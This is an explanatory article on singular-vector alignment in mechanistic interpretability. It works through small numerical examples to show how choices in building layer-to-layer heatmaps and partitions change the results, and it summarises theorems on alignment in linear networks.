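# Measuring feature and circuit structure in neural networks with singular-vector alignment and row and column heatmaps

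## Singular vectors, features and circuits

Singular-vector alignment is a method for studying how the layers of a trained neural network connect, using the network's weights (the numbers stored in it) and no example inputs. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. A researcher splits each layer's table of weights into pairs of directions, one on the input side and one on the output side, then measures how closely the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next. The matches are shown in a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells. Reordering its rows and columns can bring out blocks, which some researchers interpret as groups of signals and the connections between them. It is hard to tell how much of a block comes from the network and how much from the choices of the person who drew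 the heatmap.

### Layers, directions and the SVD

A network holds its intermediate results as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer's input or output is a channel, which is a neuron in an ordinary layer or a filter in a convolutional image network.

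A vector can also be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length one, the cosine equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen ones, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Two directions are aligned when the absolute value of their cosine is high, and two subspaces are aligned when the angles between them are small, regardless of what they represent.

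The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix as W = U S V^T. The columns of V are the input singular vectors, and the columns of U are the output singular vectors. The vectors in each set have length one and are orthogonal to one another. S contains the singular values, which are non-negative and in decreasing order. W maps each input singular vector to the corresponding output singular vector, scaled by the pair's singular value.

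Take the matrix W = [[2, 2], [1, −1]], whose rows are (2, 2) and (1, −1). Its two input directions are the diagonals of the plane:

W (1, 1)/√2 = (4, 0)/√2 ≈ 2.83 × (1, 0)

W (1, −1)/√2 = (0, 2)/√2 ≈ 1.41 × (0, 1)

W sends the rising diagonal to the first axis with strength 2.83 and the falling diagonal to the second axis with strength 1.41. These two mappings determine its effect on any other input. For example, the vector (3, 1) has a component of 2.83 along the rising diagonal and 1.41 along the falling one. Multiplying each component by its strength gives (8, 2), the same result as ordinary matrix multiplication. W is also the sum of two pieces, [[2, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, −1]], one for each pair of directions. The squared strengths, 8 and 2, add up to 10, which is the sum of the squared entries of W. By the Eckart–Young theorem, when keeping only one piece, keeping the stronger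 one leaves the smallest possible error.

The online tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains singular vectors by building the decomposition one input direction at a time. The first is the unit vector that W stretches most. Each later one is the unit vector that W stretches most among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and the process ends when no directions remain. The resulting outputs are also orthogonal. If two of them were not, turning the earlier input slightly towards the later one would produce a longer output, so the earlier input would not have been the one that W stretched most among the available vectors.

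A singular vector is therefore a direction of strongest stretching among those orthogonal to the earlier singular vectors. The definition does not depend on data, meaning or behaviour, so even a matrix of random numbers has singular vectors. W does not fully determine these vectors. Reversing the signs of an input vector and its paired output vector together leaves W unchanged, so comparisons use absolute cosines. When two singular values are equal, the individual directions are not unique.

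### Features and circuits

Researchers hope to find features along such directions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as the presence of a curve in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats each feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron. For example, InceptionV1, the image classifier the paper draws its examples from, has neurons that each respond to curves of one orientation. It also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to unrelated things like these is called polysemantic.

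Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude anything useful that a network has found and people have not. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards this one, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) require a vector with a consistent geometry, a consistent meaning and some function in the model. The function matters because a network may not use a feature that people can describe well in words, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026)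 point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a network's computation. Olah and colleagues take the components to be features and the connections to be the weights between them. Their clearest example is the connection in InceptionV1 from an early curve detector to a more sophisticated detector of the same orientation. The weights form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The strongly positive weights lie in the shape of the curve, so an early detector that fires anywhere along the curve excites the later one. The group then used their understanding of the mechanism to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They also had evidence about these neurons from real photographs and synthetic curves,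 so their interpretation did not rest on the weights alone.

In *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the online journal Distill, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared weights to the compiled instructions of a program and found it surprising that people so seldom looked at them beyond a network's first layer. They named three obstacles: a weight means little until one knows what the neurons it connects represent, meaningful interactions often run between neurons in non-adjacent layers, and there are too many weights to look at. To handle indirect interactions, they multiplied adjacent weight matrices together, ignoring the nonlinearities or replacing them with linear operations, and called the products expanded weights. To handle the number of weights, they looked at the largest ones or factored a group of weights into a few components.

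Singular-vector heatmaps use both devices and share some of the drawbacks that Voss and colleagues listed for factoring. A component can mix several meanings, as a neuron can, and it no longer lines up with the coordinates on which the nonlinearity acts. Voss and colleagues' approach left out the long tail of small weights, and they did not know how much those weights mattered.

### More features than dimensions

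Neurons can be polysemantic because a layer's features are orthogonal but rotated away from the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of features, but a well-chosen set of orthogonal directions could still separate them. Superposition is a more troublesome cause because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so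 reading along one picks up almost a third of whatever lies along the next. This leakage, called interference, causes little error because rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU filters out part of it.

An SVD cannot return that pentagon, because a matrix that acts on two dimensions has only two input singular vectors, at right angles, and at least three of the five features will lie along neither. Singular vectors also describe only the linear part of a layer, which leaves out the ReLU. Shi and colleagues use the term superposition only when the directions overlap and a single decoder (a readout rule of a stated type) recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. For two features stored in one dimension, a ReLU decoder approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

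### The residual stream and attention heads

Much of the evidence about singular vectors comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it back to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that layers read from and write to with linear maps, multiplying by their input weights to read and by their output weights to write. Because layers only add to the stream, multiplying the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, even across many layers in between.

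The stream has no preferred coordinates. Rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a heatmap with one row per stream coordinate would show an arbitrary choice of axes. Neurons behind a ReLU do have preferred coordinates, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

An attention head moves information from one token to another, and two combined matrices describe how. The QK matrix takes the vectors of two tokens and returns a score that sets how much one attends to the other. The OV matrix sets what the head copies from the attended token and where in the residual stream the copy goes. The rank of both matrices is limited by the head's dimension, often 64 or 128, while the stream may have thousands of dimensions, so most of their singular values are zero. The output singular vectors of an OV matrix are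 directions the head writes to, as in an ordinary layer. Both sets of singular vectors of a QK matrix are directions the head reads from, one set for each token, because the QK matrix writes nothing to the stream.

### From a match of directions to a heatmap

The central idea of the method is that if one layer writes along a direction that the next layer reads, the pair may be a link in a circuit. At least one well-studied case supports this. In a two-layer attention-only transformer, Elhage and colleagues compared what the first-layer heads write with what the second-layer heads read. They divided the size of the product of the two matrices by the sizes of the factors and subtracted the value expected from random matrices of the same shape. Only one first-layer head stood out, and it attends mainly to the previous token. Some second-layer heads used its output to find earlier occurrences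 of the current token and copy what had followed. Here too, the match between weights needed support from other evidence, and the group confirmed the behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

The simplest heatmap for a pair of layers is the overlap matrix, V_next^T U_current. Each row is an input direction of the later layer, each column is an output direction of the earlier layer, and each cell is the cosine between them. In the worked example above, W's output directions are the two axes. If the next layer's leading input direction is (0.6, 0.8), the top row of the heatmap is 0.6, 0.8, so the better match is with the weaker of W's output directions. Multiplying each cosine by the strength of its column changes the row to 1.70, 1.13, which reverses the order. Both versions are valid, but they suggest different conclusions about which link matters most.

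In *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert some of their matrices back into channel coordinates. The rows then represent output channels of the later layer, and the columns represent either singular directions of the earlier layer or its input channels, depending on the formula. They require anyone who uses such a matrix to state which the columns represent, and they treat visible blocks as measurements rather than proof.

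### Five assumptions

Inferring a link in a circuit from a bright heatmap cell requires five assumptions beyond the geometry, each of which can fail separately.

1. Features are directions. If a feature occupies a plane or a larger subspace, no single singular vector can represent it, though a small group of them might. Elhage and colleagues think nonlinear representations possible but generally inefficient for a network.

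2. Features are nearly orthogonal. Singular vectors always are, so several features can each match one only if the features are close to orthogonal themselves, as Franco and colleagues note. Ordinary transformer layers usually have about four times as many neurons as input dimensions, which guarantees that some neurons read along overlapping directions. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* counts the tidiness of singular vectors as a reason to expect them to be interpretable. But the factorisation imposes that tidiness on every matrix, whatever the network has learned.

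3. Large singular values mark what matters. Heatmaps usually keep only the leading directions, and the cut-off is a choice: in the worked example, a rule that keeps 75 per cent of the squared strength retains one direction and a rule that keeps 90 per cent retains both. Franco and colleagues found cases in Pythia-160M, a small language model, where the largest contributions to a head's attention came from among its smallest singular values.

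4. The nonlinearity between layers can be ignored. The matrix W above sends (−1, 1) to (0, −2), and a ReLU then erases it completely, while the opposite input (1, −1) passes untouched. The SVD treats the two alike. Voss and colleagues met a real instance in InceptionV1, where boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Detectors for the two directions have opposite weights on the same earlier neurons, so multiplying the matrices makes the influence of those neurons cancel out, although it is strong in the running network.

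5. Weights reflect use on real inputs. Suppose every input that W ever receives lies along the falling diagonal. The rising diagonal still has twice the strength and 80 per cent of the squared total, and it contributes nothing. Superposition adds a subtler problem, since overlapping directions produce nonzero connections between features that have no useful business with each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference weights a central issue for anyone who wants to go from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing its circuits in general. A heatmap computed from weights alone attempts the general description at once, without the examples that might show which connections are in use.

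## How two weight matrices become a partitioned heatmap

Liu and colleagues describe a method for turning the weights of two adjacent layers into a small grid of coloured blocks. Researchers first decompose both matrices and compare their leading directions. They can then weight the comparison by the singular values and rewrite it so that rows and columns stand for channels. Finally, they group the rows, pick the columns that matter most to each group, and add up the squared weight in each block. Most of these steps allow more than one choice, and different choices can produce very different heatmaps from the same weights.

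A small example shows how. Suppose the current layer takes two input channels to a much wider hidden layer, and the next layer takes the hidden layer back to two output channels. Each matrix then has at most two singular directions with nonzero strength. The current layer writes along u1 and u2, with strengths 3 and 2. The next layer reads along v1 and v2, with strengths 2 and 1, where

v1 = 0.8 u1 + 0.6 u2

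v2 = −0.6 u1 + 0.8 u2

### Decomposing the layers and choosing a window

The researcher first takes the SVD of each matrix, which gives W_current = U_current S_current V_current^T and the same for W_next. A layer may not have a single weight matrix, so the researcher may have to choose what to decompose. A transformer layer has several attention and feed-forward matrices. A convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, which the researcher has to flatten into a matrix. If the convolutional layer comes with a normalisation step, the researcher can fold it into the weights or leave it out. Liu and colleagues want researchers to state these choices whenever they report results.

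They also fix a convention for the signs of the singular vectors and for the basis to use when singular values are equal. The convention makes a heatmap reproducible, but it gives the chosen vectors no special meaning. If two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can rotate their singular vectors far within the plane they span while barely moving the plane. In such cases, the group recommends describing the plane by the matrix that projects onto it, which is the same whichever pair of vectors spans the plane.

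Adjacent layers often differ in width. In *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network I*, a companion paper that deals only with singular values, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pad a rectangular matrix with zeros until it is square. The padding adds zero singular values but leaves the nonzero ones unchanged. Directions with a singular value of zero carry no signal, and the SVD does not uniquely determine their orientation, so an unweighted comparison that included them would show arbitrary cosines.

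An effective-rank window keeps such directions out. Liu and colleagues define a layer's energy as the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared weights. The window is the smallest number of leading directions that holds a chosen share of this energy:

R = the smallest r for which σ1² + … + σr² ≥ (1 − ε) × (σ1² + … + σd²)

Here d is the number of singular values and ε is the share the researcher is willing to discard. The size of the window depends heavily on how fast the singular values fall. If there are 100 directions and their singular values fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, six directions hold 90 per cent of the energy. If the values fall as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, it takes 60 directions to reach 90 per cent, and if they are all equal it takes 90. A window of a given percentage can therefore contain only a few directions in one layer and most of them in another.

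In the worked example, the current layer has energies 9 and 4, so its leading direction holds 69 per cent, and the next layer has energies 4 and 1, so its leading direction holds 80 per cent. A 75 per cent window therefore keeps both directions of the current layer but only one of the next, which excludes v2 before the layers are compared. The recipe allows a separate rank for each layer, but many of its matrices use a single rank for both. The rest of the example keeps both directions of each layer unless a smaller window is stated.

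### The overlap matrix and principal angles

The overlap matrix of the example is

V_next^T U_current = [[0.8, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.8]]

Both v1 and v2 are linear combinations of u1 and u2, so the two pairs span the same plane, and the next layer can read whatever the current layer writes into the wide hidden layer. But none of the four cells is close to 1 in absolute value, because neither v1 nor v2 matches u1 or u2 individually. Anyone scanning the heatmap only for bright cells would wrongly conclude that the two layers match only partly.

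Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces match, regardless of the basis used to describe each one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors orthogonal to the ones already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the overlap matrix. In the example, the overlap matrix is a rotation, so both of its singular values are 1 and both principal angles are zero.

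Choosing a different orthonormal basis for either subspace multiplies the overlap matrix by a rotation or reflection. This changes the individual cells but not the singular values, so the principal angles stay the same. The angles measure how well two windows align as a whole. The cells show which individual singular vectors overlap, and are worth interpreting only when those vectors are well determined.

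Principal angles still depend on the window. If we keep only the leading direction of each layer, the overlap matrix shrinks to the single number 0.8 and the angle is 37 degrees. If we keep both directions of the current layer and only v1 of the next, the angle is zero again, because v1 lies in the plane of u1 and u2. If we keep all the directions of two square layers, the principal angles are always zero, because each window is the whole space. A small angle is informative only when the windows have far fewer dimensions than the space that contains them.

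### Weighting by strength

The overlap matrix treats strong and weak directions alike. The recipe has three ways to bring the strengths back, by multiplying with the singular values of the current layer (the source), the next layer (the target) or both:

Source-weighted: V_next^T U_current S_current = [[2.4, 1.2], [−1.8, 1.6]]

Target-weighted: S_next V_next^T U_current = [[1.6, 1.2], [−0.6, 0.8]]

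Total-energy: S_next V_next^T U_current S_current = [[4.8, 2.4], [−1.8, 1.6]]

The second row belongs to v2. Its largest entry in the overlap matrix, ignoring signs, is 0.8 in column 2, so v2 matches u2 best. Its largest entry in the total-energy matrix is 1.8 in column 1, because the strengths of the current layer have reversed the order, as in the earlier two-by-two example.

When each row stands for a singular direction of the next layer, that direction's singular value multiplies the whole row by the same number, so it can make the row brighter or darker but cannot change which column is largest. If the rows stand for output channels instead, each row mixes several of the next layer's singular directions, and their singular values can also change the order of the columns.

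The unweighted matrix is useful for seeing which directions resemble each other, and the total-energy matrix is useful for seeing how strongly a unit input along each of the current layer's input directions would drive each direction of the next layer.

### From directions to channels

So far both rows and columns stand for singular directions. To study neurons or filters, the researcher has to convert one or both sides back into channels. Multiplying on the left by U_next turns the rows into output channels of the next layer, and multiplying on the right by V_current^T turns the columns into input channels of the current layer. Liu and colleagues call the matrix output-realised after the first conversion and physical after both.

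| Transport matrix | Formula | Each row is | Each column is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular (the overlap matrix) | V_next^T U_current | an input direction of the next layer | an output direction of the current layer |
| Source-weighted | V_next^T U_current S_current | an input direction of the next layer | an output direction of the current layer |
| Target-weighted | S_next V_next^T U_current | an input direction of the next layer | an output direction of the current layer |
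| Total-energy | S_next V_next^T U_current S_current | an input direction of the next layer | an output direction of the current layer |
| Output-realised, scale-free | U_next V_next^T U_current | an output channel of the next layer | an output direction of the current layer |
| Output-realised | W_next U_current | an output channel of the next layer | an output direction of the current layer |
| Output-realised, total | W_next U_current S_current | an output channel of the next layer | an output direction of the current layer |
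| Physical | W_next U_current S_current V_current^T | an output channel of the next layer | an input channel of the current layer |

The factors U, S and V in these formulas contain only the directions inside the window. The formulas with W_next use the next layer's whole matrix, including directions outside its window. The recipe also has a truncated version. If the current layer keeps all its directions, the physical matrix is W_next W_current, the same kind of product that Voss and colleagues called expanded weights.

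It is easy to mistake a singular direction for an input channel, because both appear as numbered columns. Two further assumptions complete the example and show what can go wrong. Let the next layer's output directions coincide with its two output channels, so that the output-realised total matrix equals the total-energy matrix. And let the current layer's two input directions be (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) in terms of its input channels. The two versions are then

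Columns as singular directions: [[4.8, 2.4], [−1.8, 1.6]]

Columns as input channels: [[0.96, 5.28], [−2.36, −0.48]]

In the first matrix, both output channels have their largest entry in column 1, which suggests that they draw on a common source. In the second matrix, output channel 1 depends almost entirely on input channel 2, and output channel 2 depends almost entirely on input channel 1. Both matrices are correct because the output channels share a singular direction but depend mostly on different input channels. Input channel 2 excites both singular directions, with components 0.8 and 0.6. Its effect on output channel 2 is −1.8 × 0.8 = −1.44 through the first direction and 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 through the second, and these largely cancel to leave −0.48.

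The two matrices represent the same linear map in different coordinates, and the squared entries of each sum to 34.6. The change of coordinates only moves that total between cells, but this is enough to change the conclusion because heatmaps and partitions depend on which cells hold the weight. Most of the heatmaps that Liu and colleagues publish use output-realised matrices. In these heatmaps, a column shared by several groups represents a shared direction, which may spread over many input channels.

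### Grouping the rows

The next step puts the output channels into groups. Liu and colleagues describe a rule for this and also allow a clustering routine.

The rule depends on how strongly each of the next layer's singular directions writes to each output channel. For output channel r and direction a, the score is

score = σ_a² × (entry of U_next in row r and column a)²

A channel joins the group of the direction with the highest score if that score reaches a minimum and exceeds the second-highest score by a margin. All other channels go into a residual group. The researcher sets both the minimum and the margin.

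In the example, output channel 1 has scores 4 and 0, and output channel 2 has scores 0 and 1, so each channel forms its own group. If the minimum score were 2, channel 2 would go into the residual group, and everything it receives from the current layer would count as noise from then on.

The score formula uses nothing from the current layer, so the rule groups channels by what the next layer does, regardless of where their signals come from. Suppose the next layer's output directions were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) instead. The scale-free output-realised matrix would then be [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Leaving strengths aside, output channel 1 would respond only to u2 and output channel 2 only to u1. But the scores would be 1.44 and 0.64 for the first channel and 2.56 and 0.36 for the second. Because the next layer's stronger direction dominates both channels, both would join the first direction's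 row group despite having nothing in common in the scale-free heatmap.

A clustering routine can work on the transport matrix itself. Cosine clustering groups channels whose rows point in similar directions. Spectral clustering links similar rows into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest. Either would separate the two channels in the scale-free matrix just described. The researcher can also choose the number of groups, whereas the rule produces at most one group per direction in the window.

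This freedom makes a clustered partition harder to interpret. Under the rule, anyone can check each channel's assignment and see how close it came to going elsewhere. A clustering routine set to find eight groups, however, will usually return eight, whether or not the layer contains eight distinct kinds of channel. The groups also come from the same numbers that the heatmap displays, so the heatmap will inevitably look somewhat orderly, and reordering can produce blocks even from noise. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a clustered partition as a proposal. They fix the partition first and then measure how well it holds, without assuming that a slightly different matrix would produce the same groups.

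### Active columns and block energies

Each row group now needs a set of columns. For every column c, the researcher adds up the squared entries in the rows of group i:

q_i(c) = sum of the squared entries of column c in the rows of group i

A group's active columns are the highest-scoring columns that together reach a chosen share of the group's energy. Another option is to keep a fixed number of columns per group. A fixed rule breaks ties in both versions.

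With singular directions as columns and both layers' strengths included, the first group in the example has energies 23.04 and 5.76. Column 1 holds 80 per cent of the total, so the group has one active column at a threshold of 75 per cent and two at 85 per cent. The second group has energies 3.24 and 2.56. Its first column holds 56 per cent, so the group has two active columns at either threshold. This activity threshold is separate from the percentage that set the effective-rank window, and a report that mentions a "75 per cent threshold" has to specify which one.

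The researcher then reorders the matrix's rows and columns so that the rows of each group are together and the active columns are near their groups. This makes the blocks visible without changing any entry's value or any group's members. There may be no perfect order, because a column that is active for three groups cannot be next to all of them.

A second, smaller heatmap summarises the blocks. It has one row and one column per group, and each cell contains a block energy:

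E_ij = (squared entries in the rows of group i and the active columns of group j) ÷ (all squared entries in the rows of group i)

A bright diagonal cell means that a group draws most of its energy from its own active columns. A bright cell off the diagonal means that it draws on columns that are active for another group. With a 75 per cent threshold, the example gives

Columns as singular directions: [[0.80, 1.00], [0.56, 1.00]]

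Columns as input channels: [[0.97, 0.03], [0.04, 0.96]]

The second result looks like two separate channels of communication, while the first looks tangled. In the first result, both columns are active for the second group, so the top-right cell counts all of the first group's energy and equals 1.00. The rows of a block-energy heatmap don't have to add up to 1, and a group with many active columns will brighten its whole column of the heatmap.

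The diagonal requires more caution when the researcher selected active columns by an energy threshold, because this guarantees that every diagonal cell is at least as large as the threshold. At 75 per cent, even a matrix of random numbers produces a diagonal of at least 0.75. More informative are how dark the other cells are and how few columns it took to reach the threshold.

Dividing by each group's energy also hides differences in strength between groups. In the example, the first group has an energy of 28.8 and the second 5.8, yet their rows have the same range of colours. Liu and colleagues also need the undivided energies to turn a block-energy heatmap into a bound on how much weight lies outside the expected blocks.

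That bound also depends on which off-diagonal blocks the researcher accepts as legitimate sharing. The energy in the other off-diagonal blocks counts as "bad mass". Accepting every block would bring the bad mass to zero for any matrix, so a low figure means little without the list of accepted blocks. When the column sets do not overlap, merging groups and carrying over the accepted blocks can never increase the total bad energy, so a coarse heatmap may look cleaner than a fine one only because its groups were merged.

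### Core, overlap and noise

The final step assigns every cell of the transport matrix to the core, the overlap, or the noise. A cell in a group's rows belongs to the core if its column is active for that group alone, and to the overlap if its column is active for that group and at least one other. All other cells are noise, including every cell in the residual group's rows. For example, if a column is active for groups 1 and 2 but not for group 3, its entries in group 3's rows are noise.

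Each cell belongs to exactly one part, so the parts' energies add up to the energy of the whole matrix. A researcher can therefore report each part's energy as a percentage of the total. Because the sum holds for every matrix and every partition, it is not evidence that the parts differ in kind.

With singular directions as columns and a 75 per cent threshold, column 1 of the example is active for both groups and column 2 only for the second. The core is the single entry 1.6, with 7 per cent of the energy, the overlap is 4.8 and −1.8, with 76 per cent, and the noise is 2.4, with 17 per cent. In absolute value, the noise is the second-largest entry in the matrix and the core is the smallest. "Noise" in this procedure means that a cell fell outside the selected columns, so it need not be small or random.

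Liu and colleagues also compare the groups two at a time. For groups i and j, they take three blocks: the rows of i with the columns active only for i, the rows of j with the columns active only for j, and the rows of both with the columns active for both. "Only" refers to the pair, so a column active for groups 1 and 3 counts as core when they compare group 1 with group 2, although it belongs to the overlap in the partition of the whole matrix.

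Each pair has a core margin and a coherent overlap. The core margin is the smallest nonzero singular value in the two private blocks, or zero if either block is empty or contains only zeros. The coherent overlap is the largest singular value of the shared block. A pair passes if the overlap is less than a third of the margin, a condition that the stability theorems use. With input channels as columns, the example has private blocks 5.28 and −2.36 and no shared block, so the margin is 2.36, the overlap is zero and the pair passes.

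With singular directions as columns, the first group has no private column and the margin is zero, so the definitions exempt the pair from the condition. At a threshold of 85 per cent, both columns are active for both groups, so the entire matrix is overlap, with no noise and no pair left to test. The matrix then meets the formal conditions on noise and pairwise overlap even though it has no core. A report that a partition passed these tests therefore has to include how many pairs they covered and how much of the energy was core.

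The final step, Invariant Channel Mapping, labels individual channels. Within each group, it assigns SC to a preset number of rows with the most core energy, ST to other rows whose core energy reaches a threshold, and SA to rows whose pattern of core weights is close in angle to the group's leading pattern. Columns active for two or more groups are hubs. If a hub has fixed total energy and serves several groups equally, the strength it can give each group is proportional to one over the square root of the number of groups.

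The labels depend on all the earlier decisions. In the example at 75 per cent, the direction u1 is a hub when the columns are singular directions but not when they are input channels. Despite the word "invariant" in the name, the labels are stable only within limits that the group derives from the gaps between scores. A small change in the weights can alter the label of the most energetic row if that row is nearly tied with the next, but not if it leads by a wide margin.

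### One pair of layers, several partitions

The table collects the partitions that the example gives under different choices. The weights, the window and the row groups are the same throughout.

| Columns | Strengths | Energy threshold | Active columns of group 1 | Active columns of group 2 | Core | Overlap | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular directions | left out | 60% | 1 | 2 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
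| Singular directions | left out | 75% or 85% | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Singular directions | both layers | 60% or 75% | 1 | 1, 2 | 7% | 76% | 17% |
| Singular directions | both layers | 85% | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Input channels | both layers | 60%, 75% or 85% | 2 | 1 | 97% | 0% | 3% |

The core ranges from 0 to 97 per cent, even though every line follows the recipe correctly. Someone could pick the second line to show that the two output channels share a source, or the last line to show that their sources are separate. The example is tiny, and the choices might matter much less in a large layer with strong, well-separated structure, but this has to be checked for each layer.

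The last line is also the only one that stays the same at all three thresholds. This stability is a reason to trust a partition more, but only with respect to the choice of threshold. Changing the columns from input channels to singular directions still overturns the result, because the heatmap then shows which of the current layer's directions carry the inputs to an output channel, rather than which inputs reach it.

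Liu and colleagues respond to this freedom by asking for an extraction protocol, a list of decisions that the researcher fixes before looking at the final measurements. It covers:

- the type of transport matrix, which determines the weighting and the meaning of rows and columns
- the energy share or other rule that sets the effective-rank window
- the rule or clustering routine that groups the rows, with its settings
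- the energy share or fixed number that selects active columns
- the way of settling ties
- any merging of groups for display.

The list should also include the row and column order whenever the argument relies on how the large heatmap looks, and the accepted blocks whenever the report gives a figure for bad mass.

Fixing the protocol in advance matters most for clustered partitions. A researcher who tries several numbers of clusters, two weightings and a few thresholds has dozens of heatmaps to choose from, and the tidiest will look better than a typical one even if the layer has no groups. A fixed protocol prevents this selection. It also lets the researcher process other matrices in the same way and compare a block in one layer with blocks in another layer, an untrained copy of the network, or a table of random numbers.

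## Theorems on alignment between layers and on stable groups

Training can force the directions of adjacent layers to match, but the proofs cover networks much simpler than the ones people use. Other theorems start from a finished partition and give conditions under which its groups stay the same when the numbers change slightly. Both kinds of theorem are about geometry and don't establish what any direction represents.

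### Linear networks with a balanced start

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the layers still influence one another during training, so theorists use the network as a simple model of a deep network. They often replace training in small steps with gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss (the measure of error) fastest.

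Take two adjacent layers, W and W_next. The loss depends on them only through their product, W_next W. If P is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, gradient flow changes the layers at the rates

dW_next/dt = −P W^T

dW/dt = −W_next^T P

By the product rule, W_next^T W_next and W W^T both change at the rate −(W P^T W_next + W_next^T P W^T). Their difference therefore stays constant:

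D = W_next^T W_next − W W^T = constant

A network is balanced when D is zero for every pair of adjacent layers. Inserting the SVDs then gives

V_next S_next² V_next^T = U S² U^T

Both sides are the same symmetric matrix, and the columns of V_next and of U are its eigenvectors, meaning directions that the matrix only scales. If the singular values all differ, the next layer's first input direction matches the current layer's first output direction up to sign, the second matches the second, and so on. The overlap matrix then has 1 or −1 in each diagonal cell and 0 elsewhere. The two layers also have the same nonzero singular values. Because gradient flow keeps D at zero, a balanced network stays aligned throughout training, whatever the data.

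In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to networks with a fixed set of channels permanently switched off. They also point out that the balancing assumption rules out standard random initialisation. For two square layers with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, the sum of the squared entries of D is, on average, about as large as that of W W^T. Gradient flow keeps D constant whatever its initial value, so this large mismatch persists.

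The mismatch matters less as the weights grow. D scales with the square of the initial weights, so starting with weights a tenth as large makes D a hundred times smaller. If training then builds up large weights, D becomes small next to them and the leading directions nearly match. In *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) give another reason to expect this. They prove that among all pairs of matrices with a given product, an aligned and balanced pair has the smallest sum of squared weights. Earlier work had found that networks starting near zero end up close to such a minimum.

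Weight decay, a common training method that pulls every weight towards zero, also helps in this model. It adds −λW to each layer's rate of change, so D shrinks exponentially at rate 2λ. Other practical details work against the result. Training in finite steps changes D by terms proportional to the square of the step size. Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the two rates of change no longer cancel.

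### Alignment that depends on the data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked when alignment can last through ordinary gradient descent. They count two layers as aligned if the layers share a set of directions, even if the order of strength differs. For example, the strongest output direction of one layer may match the tenth-strongest input direction of the next. The heatmap of such a pair has one bright cell in every row and column, but not necessarily on the diagonal.

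Radhakrishnan and colleagues call alignment an invariant of training if some starting point keeps the network aligned at every step, keeps the singular vectors between layers fixed, and leads to zero training error. For three or more square layers and squared error, they prove that such a starting point exists only if there are orthonormal matrices U and V that make both V^T X X^T V and U^T Y X^T V diagonal, where X holds the inputs as columns and Y the targets. This means the inputs must have a set of uncorrelated directions whose associated target patterns are orthogonal.

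Suppose X X^T is [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and Y X^T is [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The uncorrelated input directions are the two axes, and the corresponding target patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are 45 degrees apart, so the condition fails. The condition holds when the network is trained to reproduce its own input, and when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. Typical multi-class classification data violate it, and alignment did not persist in the group's experiments on such data. If the network outputs a single number, however, a suitable starting point exists for any dataset that gradient descent can fit exactly.

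This is consistent with the result for balanced networks, because a balanced network can stay aligned while the shared directions turn. The stricter definition also requires the inner directions to stay fixed. For most data, then, the directions in a trained linear network may differ from those it started with, even if its layers stayed aligned throughout training.

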